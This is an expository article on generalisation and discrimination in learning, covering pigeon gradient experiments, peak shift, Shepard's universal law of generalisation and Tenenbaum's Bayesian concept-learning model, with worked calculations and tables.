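# Generalisation versus discrimination in learning systems

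## What are generalisation and discrimination, and how can they conflict?

Generalisation means treating a new case like cases the learner has already met. Discrimination means responding differently to cases that differ, and does not refer here to social prejudice. Any learner, whether an animal, a person or a computer program, needs both. Because no two situations are exactly alike, a learner has to generalise to make any use of its past. It also has to discriminate, or it would respond in the same way to everything.

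A toddler who has learned the word "dog" from the family labrador over-generalises if she also says it to a cat and a calf, because she extends a response to cases where it is wrong. If she uses the word only for labradors and not for the neighbour's chihuahua, she under-generalises, failing to extend the response to a case where it is right. Correcting one error can easily cause the other. If she goes by size alone, any cut-off low enough to include the chihuahua also includes the cat. A better clue, such as barking, would help her avoid both errors, but she has to find it first. *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour* gives a more serious example, in which a dog has bitten someone. Being wary of other dogs is sensible, but fear that spreads to a wide range of harmless dogs is damaging, and clinicians see such spreading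 in anxiety disorders.

### Pigeons, coloured lights and tones

Generalisation and discrimination got their technical meanings largely from experiments on animals. In 1956 Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish trained pigeons to peck at a small disc lit with a single wavelength. Food arrived at unpredictable intervals, about once a minute on average. They trained four groups, each with a different wavelength (530, 550, 580 or 600 nanometres, from green to orange). Pigeons rewarded this infrequently keep pecking long after the food stops, so Guttman and Kalish could then show them eleven wavelengths repeatedly, without food, and count the pecks.

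The birds pecked fastest at or near their own training wavelength, more slowly on either side of it, and hardly at all a few tens of nanometres away. Guttman's 1958 *Scientific American* article, *Experiments in Discrimination*, described the rate as falling in proportion to the difference in wavelength. The resulting curve is a generalisation gradient, which shows how a learned response weakens as a new stimulus differs more from the trained one. The gradient is steeper when the animal discriminates more sharply, and flat when it doesn't discriminate at all. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed gradients from insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and found much the same patterns whether the stimuli were lights or sounds and whether the response was learned or inborn. Intensity is an exception, because responding often keeps increasing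 as the test stimuli become brighter or louder than the familiar one.

Herbert Jenkins and Robert Harrison obtained a very different curve with sounds in 1960. One group of their pigeons pecked for food in a box where a 1000 Hz tone played whenever the light was on. When tested afterwards with tones from 300 to 3500 Hz, these birds pecked about equally at all of them, so their gradient was flat. A second group could get food when the tone played but not during silence. Their gradient had a clear peak at 1000 Hz, although they too had heard only that tone in training. Learning to tell tone from silence had changed how these birds generalised from one tone to another. A further group, which the textbook chapter *Chapter 7* describes, learned to peck at 1000 Hz and not at 950 Hz, and also produced a peaked gradient.

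In an experiment announced in 1957 and reported in full in 1959, Harley Hanson fed pigeons for pecking at 550 nm light and gave them nothing for pecking at a longer wavelength, which was 555, 560, 570 or 590 nm depending on the group. *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension* (Livesey and McLaren, 2009) reports that the birds whose unrewarded light was 560 nm strongly preferred 540 nm, which had played no part in their training, even though only 550 nm had been rewarded. Their pecking dropped off sharply at 530 nm and below. Psychologists call this effect peak shift because the strongest response moves off the rewarded stimulus, in the direction away from the unrewarded one.

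### Spence's subtraction

Kenneth Spence's theory, published twenty years before the pigeon result, offers an explanation for it. Logan (2004) lists the theory's assumptions in *Laws of Learning*. Reward creates a tendency to respond, called excitation, which is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and spreads to similar stimuli. Non-reward creates a tendency to hold back, called inhibition, which spreads in the same way from the unrewarded stimulus. The strength of the response to any stimulus is its excitation minus its inhibition.

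The arithmetic is easy to do for Hanson's case. Let excitation be a bell curve with its top at 550 nm, and inhibition a bell curve half as high with its top at 560 nm, each with a standard deviation (the usual measure of a bell curve's width) of 20 nm. These heights and widths are chosen for illustration and are not a fit to the birds. For a wavelength x, then,

net response = exp(−(x − 550)² / 800) − ½ exp(−(x − 560)² / 800)

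where 800 is twice the square of 20.

| Wavelength (nm) | Excitation | Inhibition | Net response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 520 | 0.325 | 0.068 | 0.257 |
| 530 | 0.607 | 0.162 | 0.444 |
| 540 | 0.882 | 0.303 | 0.579 |
| 544 | 0.956 | 0.363 | 0.593 |
| 550 | 1.000 | 0.441 | 0.559 |
| 560 | 0.882 | 0.500 | 0.382 |
| 570 | 0.607 | 0.441 | 0.165 |

The net response peaks near 544 nm, where the excitation and inhibition curves have equal slopes. At 550 nm the excitation curve is level but the inhibition curve is sloping, so a small step towards shorter wavelengths reduces inhibition much more than excitation, and the net response rises.

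Spence was trying to explain a different effect, transposition. An animal that has learned to choose the larger of two boxes will often choose the larger of a new pair, as if it had learned a relation. The values in the table produce this behaviour without the bird learning any relation. The imaginary bird chooses the shorter wavelength from 540 and 550 nm, as it did in training, but the longer from 520 and 530 nm. Spence's account therefore implies that transposition occurs close to the training pair and fails further away, whereas an animal that had learned "choose the shorter" would not reverse its choice.

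When there are unrewarded stimuli on both sides of the rewarded one, their inhibition should cancel and leave the peak where it was. *When time matters* cites an experiment by Ng and colleagues in which people trained this way showed no peak shift.

Subtraction predicts the direction of Hanson's effect but underestimates its size. In the table, the value for 540 nm is less than 4 per cent higher than the value for 550 nm, whereas the pigeons' preference was strong. Narrower curves or more inhibition would reduce this mismatch. A harder problem is that subtraction can only lower responding, yet Hanson's birds pecked faster at their new peak than birds trained without an unrewarded light pecked at theirs. Later theorists kept the overlapping curves and added a rule that each trial changes the tendencies in proportion to the error in what the animal expected. Livesey and McLaren report that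 models of this kind fit the animal gradients very closely.

### Failure to notice, or inference?

Researchers have disagreed about why a pigeon pecks at 540 nm at all. Karl Lashley and Marjorie Wade argued in 1946 that it pecks because it has failed to discriminate, meaning that it has not registered, or does not remember, how the new light differs from the old. On their view, wavelength is not a dimension for an animal that has never had occasion to compare wavelengths, so such an animal should have a flat gradient. Ivan Pavlov and Clark Hull had held that a learned response naturally spreads to similar stimuli, without prior experience of the differences. Others, most notably Roger Shepard, came to regard generalisation as an inference, in which the bird can see that the light is new but pecks because a light so similar probably has the same consequence. If Lashley and Wade were right,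 a learner with perfect discrimination would not generalise, so it would have no need to decide how far to do so.

Jenkins and Harrison's flat gradient seems to support Lashley and Wade, while Guttman and Kalish's peaked gradient seems to count against them, because Guttman and Kalish's birds had no discrimination training. Defenders could answer that pigeons learn to tell colours apart throughout their lives before they reach the laboratory. To test this, experimenters raised birds in a single colour, with conflicting results (see *Chapter 7*). Riley and Leuin kept birds in light of 589 nm from hatching, taught them to peck at a disc of that wavelength, and found that they pecked more at 569 nm than at 550 nm, so their gradient sloped. Peterson's ducklings, also raised at 589 nm, had nearly flat gradients over a wider range of colours. Kerr, Ostapoff and Rubel raised birds that heard only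 one pitch and found flat gradients for sound.

A further duckling experiment seems to me the most telling of the rearing studies, because it asked for more than a slope.

The experimenters raised some ducklings at 589 nm and others in white light. They then rewarded both groups at 589 nm but not at a second wavelength, which was 570 nm for some birds and 610 nm for others. According to the abstract, as reprinted on the website Behaviorist Book Club, both groups showed peak shift: birds that had learned to avoid 570 nm responded most at 600 nm, and birds that had learned to avoid 610 nm responded most at 580 nm. Ducklings raised in only one colour could therefore already order other colours by wavelength.

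The flat gradient for tones has another explanation. Later experimenters repeated the training with a 1000 Hz tone, with the pecking key lit for one group and in complete darkness for another. The gradient was shallow with the key lit and steeper in the dark, though neither group had discrimination training. The experimenters concluded that the lit key had kept the tone from gaining control of the birds' pecking. Pigeons can hear the difference between tones, as the birds that learned 1000 Hz against 950 Hz showed, so a flat gradient can simply mean that an animal has learned nothing about a feature it perceives well.

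Guttman and Kalish's data allow a more direct test of whether pigeons peck at new lights because they confuse them with the training light. Pigeons distinguish some neighbouring wavelengths better than others, so if confusion were the cause, the gradients should be narrow where colour vision is sharp and broad where it is poor. Guttman and Kalish found no such relation, according to Donald Blough's 1961 abstract on Behaviorist Book Club. This is strong evidence that confusion is not the whole explanation.

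Confusion plays some part in generalisation. *Probing the role of perception in fear generalization* combined fear conditioning in people with a task in which they judged what they saw, and found stronger fear responses when participants failed to perceive a new stimulus as different from the original. A measured gradient can therefore include both responses to stimuli mistaken for the original and deliberate extension to stimuli recognised as different. Training studies alone cannot separate the two. In *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization*, people who had learned to tell a threatening cue from a safe one generalised their fear less than people who had met only the threatening cue. The safe cue may have sharpened their perception, or they may only have learned from it where the danger stopped.

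People can also generalise from a rule rather than from similarity alone. Livesey and McLaren taught 32 participants to sort two almost identical greens, one slightly yellower and one slightly bluer, and then tested them on fifteen hues from greenish yellow to greenish blue. At first, accuracy was highest a few steps outside the training pair and fell towards the extremes, as in a pigeon's peak shift. As the test went on and the wider range of colours made the difference plainer, accuracy came to increase all the way to the extremes. A second experiment linked the early peak shift to participants who could not put the difference into words. Someone who has found the rule "yellower goes left" responds most confidently to the hues least like the training pair, so this generalisation is not a failure to tell the hues apart.

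### Three conflicts under one name

When generalisation means more than confusing one thing with another, "generalisation versus discrimination" can refer to at least three problems, and solving one does not necessarily help solve the others.

One problem is inference, or deciding how far a conclusion should extend. The toddler's evidence fits "dog" as a word for labradors, for dogs or for all four-legged animals, and she has to act before she knows which is right. Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change belief. For each hypothesis, it multiplies the prior, the degree of belief before the evidence, by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Each rescaled result is a posterior, the degree of belief after the evidence.

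Suppose the child assigns a probability of 0.6 to "four-legged animals" and 0.4 to "dogs only". Her father looks at a cat and says "not a dog". He could have misspoken or she could have misheard, so suppose the remark has a probability of 0.1 under the broad hypothesis and 0.9 under the narrow one. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.06 and 0.36, so the posterior for the broad hypothesis is 0.06 / 0.42, or about 0.14. She should now be much less ready to call a calf a dog. Examples without corrections can also narrow the range, through what Joshua Tenenbaum called the size principle.

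Peak shift makes sense in these terms. An unrewarded light at 560 nm is evidence that the rewarding range ends nearby. If the bird is at all unsure which light it is seeing, a light below 550 nm is therefore a safer choice than 550 nm itself. Baddeley, Osorio and Jones, in *Generalization of color by chickens*, trained chicks on rewarded and unrewarded colours and modelled their generalisation, including peak shift, as Bayesian inference.

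Another conflict concerns whether the representations of two inputs should overlap. A representation is the internal pattern of activity, in a brain or a network, that stands for an input. In an example from *Chapter 7*, a pigeon that has learned to peck at the letter R may also peck at P, because both letters have a vertical line and a closed half-oval. In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist built a theory on this idea, measuring the similarity of two stimuli by how much the patterns they produce in the sense organs overlap.

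A small artificial neural network can show the benefits and drawbacks of overlap. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number, called a weight, and adds up the results. In most networks, the unit then passes the sum through another simple function. Training means adjusting the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on examples. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples.

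Suppose stimulus A switches on units 1 to 4, stimulus B switches on units 3 to 6, and training on A gives units 1 to 4 a weight of 0.25 each. The response to A, the sum of these weights, is then 1. The response to B is 0.5 without any training on B, because B shares two units with A. This is generalisation. If B is unrewarded, further training might lower the weights of its four units by 0.125 each, which brings the response to B down to 0 but also reduces the response to A to 0.75. This is called interference, where learning about one item disturbs another because their representations overlap. Separate units for A and B would have prevented the interference, but also the generalisation. Going back over A would repair the damage here, since units 1, 2, 5 and 6 each respond to only one of the stimuli, but no amount of training could separate the responses if A and B switched on exactly the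 same units.

The remaining conflict is statistical and concerns how closely a learner should fit its data. A pigeon's peck counts in a single session vary by chance. A jagged curve through every count would match that session perfectly but would probably predict the next day's pecking worse than a smooth bell curve, while a straight line would miss the peak. Statisticians analyse this trade-off in terms of bias and variance. Averaging over more sessions reduces the noise that causes the difficulty, but even with perfect counts the pigeon would still have to decide how to respond to a light it had never seen.

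## Why does generalisation weaken with distance?

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in *Science* a "universal law" of generalisation that applies to all species and kinds of stimulus. Under this law, the probability of extending a response from one stimulus to another falls exponentially with the distance between them, so each further step of the same length reduces it by the same proportion. If one step halves the probability, two steps leave a quarter of it and three steps an eighth.

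The law uses distance in psychological space rather than physical distance. Psychological space is a map on which stimuli lie farther apart the more different they seem to the learner. Shepard thought that earlier searches for a law had failed because they described stimuli by their physical properties, as *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization* (2022) recounts. For example, red and violet lie at opposite ends of the spectrum, yet people judge violet to be more like red than like green. Similarity to violet therefore falls and then rises again as wavelength increases. On a map that bends the spectrum towards a circle, similarity to violet only falls as distance from it increases.

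### From confusions to a map

Shepard tested the law on existing data about geometric shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals and colours, as Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, summarise. The colour data came from people and from Guttman and Kalish's pigeons. Much of the other evidence came from identification experiments, in which participants learn a separate response to each item and sometimes give the wrong one. Shepard turned these errors into a measure of generalisation between items a and b:

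G(a, b) = √[ P(b|a) × P(a|b) / (P(a|a) × P(b|b)) ]

where P(b|a) is the probability of giving b's response to a. If people identify each item correctly 80 per cent of the time, mistake a for b 20 per cent of the time and mistake b for a 5 per cent of the time, then G is √(0.01 / 0.64), or 0.125.

Multidimensional scaling turns a table of such values into a map. A computer places one point for each item and moves the points until more similar pairs lie closer together. Shepard pioneered a version that uses only the rank order of the similarities. It assumes that similarity falls with distance, but it doesn't assume a particular curve.

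The same data can be used to build the map and test the law without circularity, because the map uses only the rank order of the similarities, which can fix distances quite tightly. Suppose four tones lie along a line and all neighbouring pairs are equally similar. The tones must then be equally spaced, so second neighbours are two steps apart and third neighbours three. If G is 0.5 for neighbours, 0.25 for second neighbours and 0.125 for third, the gradient is exponential. If the values are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, the map is the same but the gradient is a straight line. The test is weaker with few items and many dimensions, because rank order then constrains the distances less. Cheng (2000), in *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*, took the scales from theory instead, and found that bees' generalisation followed the law both for distance from a landmark and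 for direction to it.

### Shepard's derivation

Shepard explained the curve as the result of inference under uncertainty. Suppose a bird eats a berry and finds it good. Other berries of the same kind will be good too, and together they occupy a consequential region, Shepard's term for the set of stimuli that share a consequence. He assumed that the region is connected, with no gaps. The bird knows that the region includes this berry, but not where it begins or ends.

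On a single dimension, such as shade, the region is a stretch of length s that contains the berry's shade, x. With no further information, the stretch is equally likely to begin anywhere from x − s to x. It also includes a shade at distance d above x only if it begins in the top s − d of that range. The probability of this is 1 − d/s when s is greater than d, and zero otherwise.

The bird does not know s, so it has to average over all possible lengths. Shepard assumed what psychologists now call weak sampling, meaning that the berry merely happened to fall inside the region. A long stretch is more likely than a short one to cover any given shade, in proportion to its length, so each length's prior probability has to be multiplied by s. Let the prior be exponential with mean m, which makes short regions commonest and long ones progressively rarer. After rescaling, the posterior for length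 s is (s/m²) exp(−s/m), and the probability that a berry at distance d is also good is

∫ (1 − d/s) (s/m²) exp(−s/m) ds = (1/m²) ∫ (s − d) exp(−s/m) ds = exp(−d/m)

with both integrals running from d to infinity. The last step follows from writing u for s − d, which takes a factor of exp(−d/m) outside the integral and leaves m² inside. For m = 10, the probability is 0.61 at a distance of 5, 0.37 at 10 and 0.14 at 20.

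Every region in this calculation has sharp edges. Generalisation weakens gradually with distance only because the bird is unsure where those edges are, and a nearer berry falls inside more of the possible regions.

Changing the prior alters the numbers but not the general shape of the curve. For any prior, the curve's steepness at distance d equals the share of regions longer than d, divided by the mean region length. That share cannot increase as d grows, so the curve never gets steeper. (Shepard and his successors call this sagging shape concave, though most mathematicians would call it convex.) The table compares four priors, all with a mean length of 10.

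| Prior on region length | d = 5 | d = 10 | d = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Humped, with lengths near 5 commonest | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| All lengths from 0 to 20 equally likely | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Every region exactly 10 long | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last prior, under which the bird already knows the length, gives a straight line down to zero. Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, state that any reasonable prior gives an approximately exponential gradient. The approximation is better near the trained stimulus than in the tail, where the first three rows differ widely. Shepard and Kannappan single out the exponential prior because it has maximum entropy, meaning it assumes as little as possible beyond the mean.

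The derivation also requires regions to have about the same average size in every part of the map. Shepard and Kannappan argue that natural selection would favour a psychological space with this property, because it gives the best basis for generalising about unfamiliar kinds of object. If so, this would explain why the law holds for distances in psychological space but not for distances in nanometres.

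The same scheme covers discrimination, because an unrewarded stimulus helps to locate the region's edge, as in the Bayesian account of peak shift. Shepard and Kannappan built a small neural network with an input for each of twenty stimuli in a row, and internal units that each covered a range of neighbouring inputs, like candidate regions. Rewarding stimulus 10 produced an exponential gradient. After they also rewarded stimulus 12, withholding reward at stimulus 9 gave the gradient a sharp edge. They then trained ten responses in succession, rewarding each only for stimuli 10 to 14. When they taught the network a new response to stimulus 10 alone, it generalised less across the boundaries of that range.

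### Derivations from information theory

A map with a few dimensions suits tones and colours better than it suits sentences or birds, whose parts are related in particular ways. Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, replaced the map with a distance from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The distance between two items is the length of the shortest program that turns the first into the second, plus the length of the shortest program that does the reverse. A photograph and its negative differ at every point, but they are close by this measure because a very short program can swap black and white.

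The exponential comes from a link between probability and code length. An efficient code gives an outcome of probability p a code word of about −log₂ p bits, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Suppose a computer could reproduce the probabilities with which someone confuses items. A program could then get from item a to item b by describing those probabilities and adding b's code word. The shortest program from a to b can't be longer than this one, which sets an upper limit on the probability of confusion. Chater and Vitányi prove that almost all items also have a matching lower limit. Within these limits, the probability halves with each extra bit in the shortest program, and Shepard's G falls exponentially with Chater and Vitányi's distance.

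This derivation assumes only that confusion probabilities are computable, so its conclusion is loose. If describing the probabilities takes 20 bits, the upper bound is about a million times the lower bound, and many curves other than an exponential would fit between them. Experimenters also cannot calculate the distances exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program.

Sims (2018), in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, started from the limited capacity of the senses. A perceptual system that can transmit only so many bits must make some errors, and it does best to make cheap ones. A bird loses little by mistaking one poisonous butterfly for another of the same species, but may lose a great deal by mistaking it for an edible one. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with the best use of limited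 capacity, gives the ideal system's probability of perceiving b when a is present as proportional to

q(b) × exp(−k L(a, b))

Here L(a, b) is the loss from the mistake, q(b) is how often the system perceives b overall, and k is a positive number that increases with capacity. Putting this into Shepard's formula for G cancels the q terms. If correct perception has no loss and a mistake has the same loss in either direction, G equals exp(−kL). When the loss is distance in psychological space, this is Shepard's law.

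Sims found nearly exact exponential curves in nine sets of identification data, including tastes, colours, loudness, musical timbre and vibrations on the skin. But he had inferred the costs from the confusions themselves, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Data from 1955 on consonants heard through six levels of noise provided a stricter test. Noise reduces the information that gets through, and Sims used that reduction to predict the slope of each gradient closely, without adjusting any parameter. In a loudness experiment, the inferred costs were lopsided when overestimates were penalised more than underestimates, as the theory implies, and symmetrical when the penalties were equal. *Humans learn generalizable representations through efficient coding* (Fang and Sims, 2025) extends the approach to learning from reward.

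Sims also treated JPEG image compression as if it were a participant, counting each altered pixel value as a confusion. The resulting gradient was exponential as well. JPEG does not infer which images share a consequence, so an exponential gradient alone does not show that an animal makes such an inference.

Frank (2018), in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, argues that all these derivations assume more than they need. He treats the zero point of a perceptual scale as arbitrary, like the zero of the Celsius scale, so shifting the scale should only multiply the curve by a constant. Only an exponential has this property. The mathematics is correct, but the premise nearly restates the law, since it amounts to saying that equal steps always reduce generalisation by the same proportion. It is also doubtful that the zero is arbitrary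 on a scale of differences, where zero means that the two stimuli are identical.

### Tests with natural images

Most tests of the law used small sets of simple stimuli, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items. Marjieh and colleagues tested it on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 of each. They took 214,200 existing judgements of how similar two pictures were, and collected 390,819 judgements of generalisation from 2,406 people in the United States. For the generalisation judgements, participants judged how likely an animal, fruit or vegetable was to have a made-up enzyme if the one in another picture had it. The researchers used multidimensional scaling to place each set of pictures in four dimensions. The table gives the share of the variation in people's judgements that each type of curve accounted for.

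| Judgement | Pictures | Exponential | Straight line | Quadratic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity | Animals | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Similarity | Fruits | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Similarity | Vegetables | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Generalisation | Animals | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Generalisation | Fruits | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Generalisation | Vegetables | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

For similarity, the exponential fits clearly better than a straight line. A quadratic fits almost as well. It could have curved either way, but in all six cases it fell steeply at first and then more slowly, as Shepard's theory requires. The law is about generalisation, though, and there the exponential's advantage over a straight line is only about 0.02. Much of the low fit is due to noise, since each pair received about nine ratings, and the exponential still came out ahead after a statistical penalty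 for complexity. But these data support a decline that slows with distance much better than they support an exponential in particular.

Marjieh and colleagues report that similarity and generalisation judgements had a correlation of 0.71 for animals but only 0.36 for vegetables, so people deciding about a vegetable's enzymes relied on more than its overall similarity to another vegetable.

Averaging across people can itself make the curve sag. Suppose two people's generalisation starts at 1 and falls in a straight line, reaching zero at a distance of 5 for one and 15 for the other. Their average is 0.33 at 5 and 0.17 at 10, which gives a bent curve that describes neither person. Psychological space may also change for a single person. *The probabilistic and dynamic nature of perception in human generalization behavior* points out that perception differs between people, changes over time within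 the same person and shifts with learning.

### Pointed and rounded peaks

The best-known exceptions to the law are Gaussian gradients, bell curves that fall in proportion to exp(−d²) instead of exp(−d). Chater and Vitányi cite many identification experiments that produced them. The two curves differ most in their peaks and tails. At a distance of 0.1, the exponential is 0.90 and the Gaussian is 0.99. At a distance of 2, the exponential is 0.14 and the Gaussian is 0.02.

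Chater and Vitányi suggest that Gaussian curves appear when participants have trouble telling the stimuli apart, and exponential ones when perception is not the limiting factor. Sensory noise blurs small differences, so a learner responds almost equally to stimuli very close to the original, and the curve has a round peak. A learner who sees the difference clearly has reason to respond less to even a slightly different stimulus, because it may lie outside the region. Frank's alternative explanation is that a Gaussian arises when the total difference combines several interchangeable dimensions, so a round peak does not prove that perception is poor.

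If the perceptual explanation is right, the shape of the peak helps to distinguish failing to tell stimuli apart from choosing to treat them alike, the two possibilities in Lashley and Wade's dispute. It also exposes a mismatch between Shepard's derivation and his evidence, which Chater and Vitányi point out. The derivation is about inferring which things share a consequence, but much of the evidence consists of confusions. Someone who mishears one consonant as another has not concluded that the two have anything in common. Sims's account applies directly to such errors, while Shepard's applies more naturally to questions like the one about enzymes.

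Individuals also differ in how far their generalisation depends on what they perceive. *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour* used a statistical model to classify participants in two experiments. Responses followed the perceived difference from the threatening stimulus in 12.5 per cent of participants in the first experiment and 45 per cent in the second. In a further 27.5 per cent in each, responses followed the physical difference, regardless of variations in perception. The responses of 5 per cent in the first experiment and 7.5 per cent in the second barely weakened with distance, and were at least 70 per cent as strong to the most different stimulus as to the original.

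## How can a few examples show a learner how far to generalise?

Shepard's derivation deals with a learner who has met a single example. Most learners soon meet several, and often nobody tells them what falls outside the concept. Parents point out dogs to a child, but they seldom point at something else and say that it isn't a dog. In *A Bayesian Framework for Concept Learning*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Joshua Tenenbaum (1999) asked "how far and in what ways to generalize a concept" from examples alone. Tenenbaum's answer was that a few examples can indicate where a concept ends if the learner takes into account how someone chose them.

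The model starts from a hypothesis space, which contains all the candidate concepts that the learner considers. Each hypothesis h is a set of things, such as all labradors or all dogs, and has a prior probability. Bayes' rule turns the priors into posteriors once the learner has seen a set of examples, X. The learner then predicts by hypothesis averaging, which means weighing every hypothesis by its posterior instead of picking one. Since a hypothesis either includes a new item y or doesn't, the average is simply a sum:

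P(y belongs to the concept | X) = Σ P(h | X), over every h that includes y

Shepard's bird did the same when it averaged over regions of different lengths. Tenenbaum mainly changed the likelihood, the probability of the examples under each hypothesis.

### Where the examples come from

Suppose a chick pecks at four berries at random, and all four happen to be dark and good to eat. Perhaps only dark berries are good, or perhaps all berries are. The evidence favours neither hypothesis, because the chick's choice of berries had nothing to do with which ones are good, and both hypotheses imply that these four would be. Shepard's derivation assumes this kind of sampling, which is called weak sampling. Under it, a hypothesis has a likelihood of 1 if it includes all the examples and 0 otherwise.

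Now suppose the chick's mother picks four berries at random from the good ones, and again all four are dark. If berries of every shade were good, four dark ones in a row would be a coincidence. If only dark berries were good, there would be nothing to explain. This is strong sampling, in which the examples come from the concept itself. One random draw from a concept with |h| members has a probability of 1/|h| of producing any particular member, so for n independent draws

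P(X | h) = 1 / |h|ⁿ

provided that h includes all the examples. Otherwise the likelihood is 0, as before. If a third of all berries are dark, each dark berry from the mother triples the odds in favour of "only dark berries are good", and four of them multiply the odds by 81. Tenenbaum named this effect the size principle. Under strong sampling, a smaller hypothesis that fits the examples gains on a larger one with each further example.

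The same four berries therefore justify different conclusions depending on who chose them. In *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, Tenenbaum considers weak sampling the natural assumption when the learner or chance selects the items and a teacher only labels them. A toddler who points at four labradors, asks "dog?" each time and hears "yes" has learned nothing about whether the word also covers chihuahuas. If her father chooses four dogs to name and they are all labradors, she has some reason to think that the word means labradors. The draws also have to be separate. In *Bayesian concept learning*, a summary of the thesis, Murphy (2006) points out that hearing a name three times for the same object does not count as three examples.

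### The number game

Tenenbaum's best-known illustration uses whole numbers from 1 to 100. A computer program accepts the numbers that fit a simple rule and shows the player a few of these, picked at random. The player then judges which other numbers the program would accept.

Suppose a player considers only five rules, all equally probable at the start. To find the posteriors, the player sets aside any rule that excludes an example, divides each remaining prior by the rule's size once for every example, and rescales the results to add up to one. ("Powers of two" leaves out 1 here, so it has six members: 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64.)

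| Rule | Members | After 16 | After 16 and 8 | After 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powers of two | 6 | 0.495 | 0.930 | 0.9998 |
| Squares | 10 | 0.297 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiples of four | 25 | 0.119 | 0.054 | 0 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.059 | 0.013 | 0.0002 |
| All numbers | 100 | 0.030 | 0.003 | 0.00001 |

After 16 alone, the odds in favour of "powers of two" over "even numbers" are 50/6, or about 8 to 1. After all four examples they are (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. A program that accepted all even numbers could have produced these four, but it would have been very unlikely to produce four powers of two in a row.

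Hypothesis averaging predicts whether a number fits the rule by adding the posteriors of the hypotheses that include it. The number 36 is a square, a multiple of four and an even number, so after the player has seen 16, the probability that 36 fits is 0.297 + 0.119 + 0.059 + 0.030, or about 0.50. The next table compares the results for four test numbers with what the same player would conclude under weak sampling.

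| Test number | Strong sampling, after 16 | Strong sampling, after all four | Weak sampling, after 16 | Weak sampling, after all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.0002 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 87 | 0.03 | 0.00001 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Under weak sampling, the player becomes more willing to accept 10 and 87 after seeing four powers of two. The examples eliminate squares and multiples of four, and the three remaining rules stay equally probable however many more powers of two the player sees. Murphy makes the same criticism of weak sampling, that the learner never settles on the right concept because no number of examples can distinguish it from a larger concept that contains it.

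Adding more rules changes the figures, but the pattern after one example is similar. Gureckis Lab's *Bayesian Number Game*, an online demonstration of the model, gives "powers of four" a posterior of 0.33 when the only example is 16, "powers of two" 0.16 and "even numbers" 0.02. The number 4 satisfies all three rules and several others that fit 16, so its probability of belonging to the concept, averaged across the rules, is 0.67, compared with 0.01 for the number 3.

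The size principle works only in combination with suitable priors. "Powers of two except 32" also fits the four examples, and because it has only five members, its likelihood is about twice that of "powers of two" (the ratio is (6/5)⁴). The rule "16, 8, 2, 64 and nothing else" has the highest likelihood, so a player who relied on likelihood alone would always choose the list of examples and never generalise. "Powers of two" is the most probable rule only if rules like these start with much lower priors, as one would expect if the player finds them unnatural.

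With either kind of sampling, examples can help a player generalise only if the prior favours some sets over others. If a player gave the same prior to all 2¹⁰⁰ sets of numbers between 1 and 100, then for every set that contained the examples and 32 but not 87, there would be an equally probable set of the same size with 87 in place of 32. The two numbers would end up with the same probability, and so would every other number not yet seen.

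### Eight players

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum tested the model on eight people. On each trial they saw one or more examples and rated how likely each of 30 test numbers was to belong to the same concept. Single-example trials came first so that the longer sets would not influence those ratings.

After one example, people rated most test numbers fairly similarly, with slightly higher ratings for numbers that seemed more like the example. When the example was 16, they rated 8 above 9 and 6, and 17 above 87. The preference for 17 fits closeness to 16, but arithmetic also mattered, because people rated 8 above 9 even though 9 is nearer to 16.

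Other trials gave four examples that fitted a simple rule. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people rated nearly every test number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it was not. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, they did the same with multiples of ten, although "multiples of five" and "even numbers" also fitted the examples.

In the remaining trials, the four examples (such as 16, 23, 19 and 20, or 60, 52, 57 and 55) were close together but fitted no simple rule. Ratings fell gradually outside the range of the examples and dropped below 0.5 about two or three units beyond it.

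Tenenbaum's model for this experiment had 5,083 hypotheses. They included all 5,050 runs of consecutive numbers, from single numbers up to the whole range. The other 33 were mathematical, such as odd numbers, primes, squares, numbers with the same last digit, and multiples or powers of a small number. He split half the prior probability equally among the mathematical hypotheses and gave the other half to the runs, favouring those of medium length. Each mathematical hypothesis therefore started about 150 times as probable as the average run.

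The model's predictions accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in people's average ratings (R² = 0.91). Tenenbaum also tested two reduced versions. One had no size principle, so it treated all fitting hypotheses alike, and its R² was 0.74. Its predictions were accurate after one example but still too broad after four. The other had no averaging and kept only the smallest fitting hypothesis. Its R² was 0.47, because it could reproduce the sharp rules but not the gradual declines.

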